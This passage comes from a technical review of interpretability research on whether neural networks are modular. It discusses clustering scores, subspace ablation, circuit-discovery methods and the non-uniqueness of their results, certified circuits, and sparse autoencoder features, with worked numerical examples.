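As Lange and colleagues acknowledge, MNIST may have no modular solution. The two kinds of group might match more closely on a task with clearer parts, but their result shows that a match can't be assumed. The downstream groups are the better starting point for working out what would break if a group were missing. Even these may not predict the effect of removing a neuron altogether, because they reflect only very small changes.

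Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. This may be why Filan and colleagues found lower n-cuts with dropout. Removing one neuron from such a cluster may have little effect, because the others serve as backups.

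### Doubts about scoring neural networks with Q

Lange and colleagues doubt that Q's null model, which rejoins edges at random, is the right comparison when the edges are similarities between neurons. Similarities can't be rearranged freely, because if neuron A behaves almost exactly like B, and B almost exactly like C, then A must also resemble C.

In the Selection Theorems for Modularity project, described on the forum LessWrong in 2022, a small group of researchers looked for reasons evolution or training would select modular systems. They were unhappy with Q as a measure for neural networks because they thought a measure of modularity should depend on how much information the parts exchange. For example, a large weight from a neuron whose activation never changes carries no information about the input.

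Another problem with reading connection strength from weights is that a neuron's weights can change without changing what the network computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose such a neuron receives weights of size 2 from one group and sends weights of size 2 to another. If we triple its incoming weights and its bias, and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network gives exactly the same output for every input. But in the graph, the neuron is now connected to the first group by weights of 6 and to the second by weights of 0.67. The opposite rescaling would connect it more strongly to the second group. The same problem affects n-cut. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they rescaled the neurons to a standard size to keep the result meaningful. They measured ordinary fully connected networks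 without rescaling the trained weights.

### Modules that lie between neurons

All these methods assign whole neurons to groups, so they fail if each neuron takes part in several functions, even when the functions themselves are separate.

Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, s and t. The first neuron's activation is s + t and the second's is s − t, so s lies along the direction (1, 1) and t along (1, −1). If s is 3 and t is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. The rest of the network can recover s as half their sum and t as half their difference.

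Silencing the first neuron leaves activations of 0 and 2. The sum is now 2 and the difference −2, so both quantities are wrong. Subtracting 3 from both neurons instead removes everything along (1, 1) and leaves activations of 1 and −1. The sum is then 0 and the difference is still 2, so s is gone and t is intact. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each quantity on its own axis, but no grouping of the original neurons separates them.

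A rotation can't always separate s and t. If s lay along (1, 0) and t along (1, 1), they would be 45 degrees apart, and no rotation would change that angle. A more general linear map, which can also stretch and shear, would separate them.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this idea in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* by comparing maps that only reorder the neurons, maps that rotate the axes, and general linear maps with limited distortion. Each map divides the transformed activations into three blocks, called subspaces, one for each of two chosen functions and one for everything else.

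Saha and colleagues' main experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time. Each had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They chose two of these tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and indicating which of two stimuli is stronger. They fitted each map so that a simple readout from the first block could perform the first task and one from the second block could perform the second.

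The causal test came next. At every time step, the researchers set one block to zero, converted the result back into neuron activations, and let the network continue. They then measured its accuracy on both tasks and calculated an index:

index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

with 0 in place of any negative result. If removing the first block lowers accuracy on its own task by 0.6 and on the other by 0.1, and removing the second lowers accuracy by 0.5 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A high index means that each function can fail without the other, much as Sternberg requires of separate processes.

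| Division | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had found specialised groups of neurons in softplus networks, where activations are never negative, but not in tanh networks, where they can be. In the tanh networks, searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. However, the search could separate the two functions once it allowed for directions that combine several neurons.

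A flexible enough map might separate anything, so Saha and colleagues tested this in a second kind of network, which had to report either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. Fitted linear maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of distortion and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The separation therefore depends on something in the network.

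### What the choice of tasks decides

The analyst chooses both functions before the search begins, and the result depends heavily on which pair they choose. Saha and colleagues picked the two tasks in the table because they have no computation in common. They also tried a pair in which one task was the other with an added delay, and a pair in which both tasks shared their main computation. Even at the best setting, neither pair had an index above about 0.05.

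The method found no division where the tasks overlap, which counts in its favour. But this also means that a network is modular only relative to a pair of tasks, and the same tanh network is modular for one pair and not for another. The experiment tests whether one named function can be removed while sparing the other. It doesn't show which functions the network would divide into if nobody had named any, and a high index doesn't guarantee that another fit would return the same subspaces.

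The paper extends its claim to image and language models, where its evidence is weaker. In these models the researchers tested the subspaces by retrieval, although the abstract mentions ablation. For the image model Swin-Base, they fitted one subspace to content (what a picture shows) and another to artistic style, then looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in both. With a general linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. When the map could only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1.

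A network may not rely on information in the places where researchers can retrieve it. In the colour-and-motion networks, Saha and colleagues could predict the strength of the colour or motion signal fairly well from single directions, but removing any one of those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For the image and language models, they list removing the subspaces and measuring the effect on behaviour as a natural next step.

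### Communities in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for communities of modules in three related language models, Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They use "module" for a single block of weights, such as one of the matrices in an attention layer, and "community" for a group of these blocks.

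They built the graph in four steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled the cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, that questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets require.
2. The researchers pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded what share of each block's weights was essential, giving less weight to datasets on which pruning changed the accuracy a lot.
3. They combined the two sets of results into a score for every skill in every block.
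4. They joined each pair of blocks by an edge whose weight is the sum, over all skills, of the product of the two blocks' scores.

With only two skills, blocks scoring (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) would have an edge weight of 0.74, while the first block and one scoring (0.1, 0.9) would have an edge weight of 0.27. A high weight therefore means that two blocks seem to matter for the same skills. The blocks need not be connected to each other in the model, and changing one need not affect the other. The weights also depend on ChatGPT's labels and on the pruning method.

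Bhandari and colleagues divided the graph with the Louvain algorithm. The communities of blocks differed significantly in their mix of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the blocks they shared, the groups did not match the standard categories of cognitive science, such as memory and language.

The researchers then tested the communities by fine-tuning, or further training, on datasets that matched a community's skills. They updated either only the blocks in that community or an equally large random set. Updating the community changed the weights most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over the random set. Updating every block gave the highest accuracy.

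This was a fair test of whether the communities help with learning, and they didn't. It doesn't show whether the model uses them to perform the skills. To test that, the researchers could have removed a community and checked whether its skills suffered more than others. Knowledge may also be spread or duplicated across blocks, as Bhandari and colleagues suggest, so that many different sets of blocks can learn the same thing.

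They compare the models to three kinds of nervous system. In their account, the octopus has parts that work largely on their own, the human brain has specialised regions with a few links between them, and the brains of birds and small mammals have specialised regions that depend heavily on each other. They place language models closest to the brains of birds and small mammals, because the communities have many links between them and fine-tuning a single community brought no benefit. The comparison is loose because edges in animal studies usually represent nerve fibres or shared activity, while a graph of similar skill scores could be highly interconnected for quite different reasons.

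### Charging a network for its connections

Ordinary training only adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and doesn't penalize long or numerous connections. The neurons in a layer have no positions, so no connection is longer than another, and swapping two neurons along with all their weights doesn't change the network's output. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but the penalty doesn't depend on which neurons they connect. Ordinary training therefore lacks the pressure that produced modules in the simulations of Clune and his colleagues.

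In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position in space and penalized each connection in proportion to its length multiplied by the size of its weight. The method also occasionally swapped neurons to shorten the connections. Networks trained on a formula with independent parts tended to separate into visibly distinct pieces.

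Filan and colleagues used a simpler method. Before training, they randomly gave each neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the others. They then trained the networks as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks without tags, and were just as accurate. The final clusters presumably follow the random tags, so strong clusters can exist without reflecting any division in the task. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

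Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Instead of penalising connection length, they added random noise to every neuron's activation during training. When all neurons had the same amount of noise, the networks learned the functions but mixed the four inputs together and separated them again later. When the noise increased with a neuron's activity, as it does in the brain, the connections formed four clear clusters.

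For a network with one hidden layer, the researchers worked out how much error the noise adds on average:

added error = σ² × sum over connections of w² × |h|^α

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, w is the weight of a connection from a hidden neuron to an output, and h is the hidden neuron's activation. If α is 0, the noise is equally strong in all neurons, and the formula no longer depends on the activations and is the same as weight decay. If α is 1 or 2, the noise grows with the activation, so the formula penalizes neurons that are very active and have large outgoing weights.

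An example shows why this can discourage mixing. Suppose two ReLU neurons must pass on s and t, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The neurons can carry s and t separately, each with an outgoing weight of 1, or they can carry the mixtures s + t and s − t + 1. The added 1 keeps the second activation from going negative. The next layer can recover s and t from the mixtures with outgoing weights of size 0.5. With α = 2 and σ = 1, the average added error is about 0.67 for the separate neurons and 1.17 for the mixed ones. With α = 0, the mixed neurons don't have this disadvantage.

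Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with an equivalent penalty and again got modules. Neither method guarantees modules, however. A linear network trained with α = 2 did not form clusters, and the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. Stronger noise made the clusters clearer but the network less accurate.

Methods like these could matter a great deal if developers used them to build systems that are easier to inspect, but their results are weak evidence about systems trained without them. A penalty that produces four modules shows that a modular solution exists and that the penalty favours it. In this case, the researchers had also built the four parts into the task. The networks with uniform noise are closer to ordinary ones, since weight decay is common. They learned the same four functions without forming clusters of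 neurons, though the functions might still occupy separate subspaces of the kind Saha and colleagues look for.

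## Circuits found for a single behaviour

Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a network that produce one behaviour and leaves the rest undivided, whereas clustering divides the whole network. Researchers test each part of a circuit by intervening on it, so they have better grounds for calling a circuit a module in the causal sense than for calling a cluster one.

### How researchers find a circuit

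Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the circuits behind a simple copying task. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the model reads five random tokens, a sixth that serves as the target, ten more as a distraction, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target. The search takes seven steps:

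1. Choose a behaviour, in this case predicting the target.
2. Collect prompts, and give each one a corrupted partner that removes the reason for the behaviour. Here, random tokens replace the second appearance of the first five.
3. Choose the units. Most researchers use attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a language model that process each token's information separately), with edges for the information that passes between them. Others use single neurons.
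4. Choose an ablation: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value on another prompt, such as the corrupted partner. Researchers call the last option resampling.
5. Choose a metric. It could be accuracy, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the intact model and is 0 if they match.
6. Set a threshold, τ, for how much the metric may change when an edge goes.
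7. Ablate the edges one at a time. If the metric changes by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it. The edges that remain are the circuit.

ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the last step. Faster methods such as EAP-IG use the output's response to small changes to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keep the edges with the highest scores.

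The circuit's boundary depends heavily on the threshold, τ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues raised or lowered τ by a factor of 2.5, the circuits shrank or grew by a factor of two to three. They chose a threshold for each model by balancing the circuit's size against its faithfulness. This is sensible, but nothing in the network determines where that balance should lie.

An edge belongs to a circuit because removing it changes the behaviour, regardless of how densely the circuit's members connect to each other. Density would be little help in a language model, because its heads and blocks communicate by reading from and adding to a shared running total, so almost every component has an edge to every later one. A circuit may use very few of these edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit with only three edges for indirect object identification, in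 which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Circuits for different behaviours can share parts.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose units A and B both output 1 when the text calls for a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and the model gives that answer whenever A + B is above 0.5. When the text calls for the answer, the sum is 2. Setting either unit to zero leaves 1, which is still enough, so an analyst who ablates each unit and restores it before trying the next will conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero leaves 0, and the model no longer gives the answer.

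This network has two minimal circuits, A alone and B alone. ACDC will find one of them, because it doesn't restore what it removes. If it tests A first, it removes A and then has to keep B, and vice versa. The result therefore depends on the order of testing, and nothing in the network favours either order.

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is faithful by ablating everything else, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Suppose A and B can each produce the behaviour alone. Each is faithful but not necessary, since the other takes over when it is ablated. The two together pass both tests but aren't minimal. Looking for the smallest faithful circuit therefore means choosing between A and B arbitrarily, while requiring necessity gives a single answer, the pair. The difficulty comes from what the test requires, as it does with the two kidneys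 in the debate over mutual manipulability.

The language model GPT-2 contains backup attention heads, which contribute little to indirect object identification until researchers ablate the heads that normally perform it. If B were a backup like these, inactive until A failed, A alone would perform the task in the intact network, and B would matter only because of the ablation.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

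Nobody can check every possible circuit in a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check them all. They wanted to know whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets the stated standards of validity.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

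They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. One neuron can fit several gates. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count every activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. Both gates fit the neuron perfectly, but they counted an interpretation only if the later neurons also fit it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

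Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also left more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

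For networks trained on various two-input gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

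However, the counts overstate the disagreement about boundaries. Adding a neuron that makes no difference to a circuit that computes XOR gives a larger circuit that also computes XOR and is counted separately. Many of the 85 may therefore differ only in unnecessary parts. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

It is hard to extrapolate from these networks to language models. Language models are much larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also use their parts for far more tasks, which may reduce it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change.

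### Different circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues looked for two circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 that shared as few edges as possible. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and share only 96, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. With everything outside it set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one every time.

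Unlike A and B, these circuits aren't spare copies of each other. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, the model preferred the right name in 46% of cases, which is no better than guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Those 96 shared edges may be crucial, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit may interfere with it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model performs one task through many separate mechanisms during normal operation. Their example is weaker evidence for this than the low overlap suggests, because two circuits that share few edges can still connect many of the same heads and blocks. An algorithm that selects from 32,500 edges might also assemble a circuit that can do the task but the intact model doesn't rely on. The result does show that a circuit can be small, accurate and necessary without being unique.

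Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits for the same task do different things. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often they appear in the training text, and added a control that mixed all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each band and for the control. Across five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carries over to other bands |
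|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation in overlap was unrelated to the bands. In the largest model, circuits found with different sets of prompts from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

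The last column comes from a transfer test. The researchers took the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions as a core, then added the edges particular to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, adding those edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. If the edges had been specialised for rare tokens, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones.

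Their explanation resembles the example of A and B. A model often has several routes for the same information, so ACDC can remove any one of them but not all. Small differences between prompt sets then determine which route it removes first.

### Whether different circuits carry out one mechanism

The disagreement between circuits matters less if they are different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues have good evidence that this is true of the circuits for the copying task. Earlier researchers had found that language models copy in two steps. Some heads record which token came before each token, and others use this record to find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lay in the core.

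The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models in which a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks. The tests detected this difference in all six. The overlap was 0.21 between circuits for different rules and 0.79 between circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

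Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the main test on a grammar task, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit carried over. The tests still cover only two simple tasks in one family of fairly small models. The researchers also cite evidence that a single head can carry different signals in indirect object identification depending on how the prompt is worded, so even identical circuits might perform different computations.

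The evidence for a common mechanism doesn't determine the circuit's boundary. The core depends least on the choice of prompts, but in Pythia-1.4b it achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the remaining accuracy, but that cutoff is another threshold that the analyst sets.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether its members are edges or whole components. When evaluating a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, evaluating the core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. An analyst could describe the core as a nearly complete list of the components involved, but not as a list of the connections that matter.

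### Coarse units and fine units

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

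One study used two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate each unit's effect on each of 1,000 examples of a task. For each example, it ranked the units by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. A unit joined the task's circuit if it was kept in at least half of the examples. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of the units each example uses. It is specific if ablating it hurts performance on its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

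| Units and method | Share of an example's units in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to one task. When the circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating the addition circuit hurt a model's performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science-question circuit did. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but most of the neurons that mattered for one example didn't matter for half of the others. This difference between the two kinds of circuit remained when the researchers set ablated units to their average values instead of zero.

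Many shared parts may be ones that every task needs, like the transistors that all three games needed in Jonas and Kording's processor. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so ablating it removes whatever any task was using there. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a model might benefit from reusing its parts. The circuit for addition may therefore contain the parts that addition needs but reveal little about how the model adds.

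The researchers compared tasks in pairs and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the intended one, so even the unshared components were not specific to one task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy compared with 25% for the other tasks.

The results for neurons depend on the rule that a unit must matter in half of the examples. When the threshold was 75%, the neuron circuits covered less than 2% of what each example used, and at 85% they covered almost nothing. The 50% rule also lets a circuit include neurons that many examples never use. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better thought of as a fuzzy set of parts that varies with the input.

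The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. This counts against treating either method's boundary as a fact about the model, but only if both methods give acceptable circuits. EAP-IG and ACDC also disagreed in the copying experiments, but EAP-IG's circuits were much worse. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's got at most 15% of prompts right, while ACDC's got at least 88% right.

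### Zero ablation and resampling

Whether a group of neurons belongs to a circuit can depend on the choice of ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, which answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had strong effects when set to zero.

Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other questions about capitals left the preference unchanged, although the zeroing results would usually count as good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

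The two results differ because the neurons' activations hardly varied between questions. Their typical size was about 2.5, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relied on these neurons, but they seemed to carry no information about which capital was correct. This resembles the dispute over the bicycle's bottom bracket. Zero ablation counts a fixed contribution as part of the mechanism because removing it impairs the behaviour, while resampling leaves it out because it doesn't vary with the question.

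Analysts can therefore choose an ablation to suit their question. They might use zero ablation to find what the model needs in order to answer, but they should use resampling to find where it distinguishes France from Sweden. Zero ablation can also put the network into a state it would never normally reach. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zero ablation to evaluate ACDC's circuits on the copying task, the accuracy of the three largest models fell to nearly zero.

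### When several groups can change an answer

Yavuz also studied questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". The company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing other neurons could also cause it.

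The experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

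Changing the model's preference rarely required the full group. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, with the right answer leading by less than 4 points on its internal scale, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

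Simple arithmetic could produce this result. Suppose that replacing any one of four neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 2 points. If the lead is 3, replacing any two neurons changes the answer, so the first two and the last two are separate alternatives. If the lead is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap. If the lead is 7, all four are needed. The neurons do the same thing in each case, but the number of alternatives depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer. The effects in the experiment did add up roughly this way, though replacing larger subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of the individual effects.

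These alternatives also differ from A and B, because removing A alone left the behaviour intact, while intervening on either of Yavuz's subsets could disrupt it. Both subsets may be parts of one circuit, just as cutting a wire in either of two places turns off the same lamp. The experiment shows that more than one set of neurons can change an answer, but not that the model has two separate ways of reaching the right one.

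### Whether prediction and control need a unique circuit

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to their own results. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations would work equally well.

This works for some kinds of control. Yavuz's groups had much the same effect on rewordings of a question and little effect on other questions. Someone who only wants to change the answer to the Lion King question can use any group that changes it.

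A circuit found for a single behaviour is less useful for removing that behaviour. In the example of A and B, either unit alone is enough to predict the answer, but the behaviour continues if an engineer ablates only A. To remove it, the engineer has to know every route that produces it. The engineer also needs to know what else depends on the parts, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that ablating a circuit of heads and blocks would damage many unrelated abilities.

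What an analyst predicts about a model can also depend on which circuit they happen to find. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones. Circuits found with more common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones, probably because they were smaller. An analyst who had found only the second kind would have expected the model to struggle with rare tokens, but it copied them almost perfectly.

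### Certified Circuits

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the exact examples used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this by running any discovery algorithm 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random selection of the examples. For image classifiers, they usually deleted each example with a probability of 60% and kept a unit only if it appeared in more than 95% of runs. They certified a unit as outside the circuit if it was absent from more than 95% of runs. Units that met neither threshold were left uncertified and also excluded from the circuit.

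The number of changes to the examples that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where τ is now the required share of runs and p is the probability of deleting an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. To see why, suppose someone replaces one example. In 60% of runs, the method deletes that example anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. A unit that appeared in more than 95% of the original runs must therefore appear in more than 55% of the new ones, which is still a majority. With two replacements, the figure falls to 31%, and the guarantee fails.

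Anani and colleagues say the decision about each certified unit is guaranteed not to change. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker guarantee. A unit that fell to 55% would still be in most of the circuits but would miss the 95% cut-off if someone repeated the whole procedure with the new examples.

A guarantee that covers more changes requires deleting more of the examples. At the same cut-off, covering 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the examples in every run, which is practical only with a large set of them.

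The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and performed at least as well. In GPT-2, they achieved perfect accuracy on indirect object identification with 13% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they used 34% of the units and had 95% accuracy, compared with 70% and 83% for ordinary circuits. When the researchers repeated the search on unusual pictures of the same objects, the certified circuits usually changed less.

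The accuracy figures for images are less impressive than they look because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%. On one set of difficult pictures, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, while the full network was 7% accurate. A circuit that does so much better than the network isn't reproducing the network's behaviour, even if it has isolated something useful about its class.

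Certification narrows the choice of circuit because it discards units that appear only with certain examples. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. The analyst still chooses the units, the ablation and the algorithm, and changing any of them may change the certified circuit.

A stable circuit is also not necessarily unique. Suppose either of two units, A and B, would do equally well. If the algorithm always tests A before B, all 1,000 runs will return B, and B will be certified. If it picks the order at random, each unit will appear in about half of the runs, so the method will abstain on both and the certified circuit will be empty.

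## Features from sparse autoencoders

A circuit search chooses among parts the network already has, such as attention heads or neurons. Researchers who look for features have to find the parts first, mainly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features, each of which is a direction from a large learned dictionary.

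Many researchers hope to use SAEs to list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by checking whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes in the activations at one place in a network, for one token at a time. If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes:

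f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder, on the upper line, gives every feature in the dictionary a coefficient. The function σ prevents negative coefficients and sets most coefficients to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction (a column of D) by its coefficient and adds the results. The output, x̂, is a reconstruction of x. Analysts call a feature active when its coefficient is above zero.

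Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the coefficients)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the other term is a sparsity penalty, whose strength λ the analyst chooses. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty, and the analyst chooses k instead of λ.

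Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Coefficients of 3 and 4 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the activations exactly, and so does a coefficient of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair of features and 0.5 for the single feature, so the loss is lower with the single feature.

The analyst also chooses the layer, the training data and the size of the dictionary. Reconstruction error doesn't identify a natural size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active features per token stayed between about 35 and 44.

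### What changes in a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE's features form a complete set and whether each feature is atomic, with no smaller parts. To test completeness, they "stitched" features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowers the error, the smaller SAE was missing some information. If it raises the error, the new feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so the researchers use it to replace the old features it overlaps with.

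The researchers couldn't try every combination, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature in a larger GPT-2 dictionary as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they set the threshold at 0.4. The number of new features therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of threshold, but adding these features did lower the error on average.

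An SAE with 1,536 features, for example, had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the phrase feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was missing something, not just describing the same things more coarsely.

Other features in larger dictionaries are finer versions of features found in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues describe earlier research in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger SAE.

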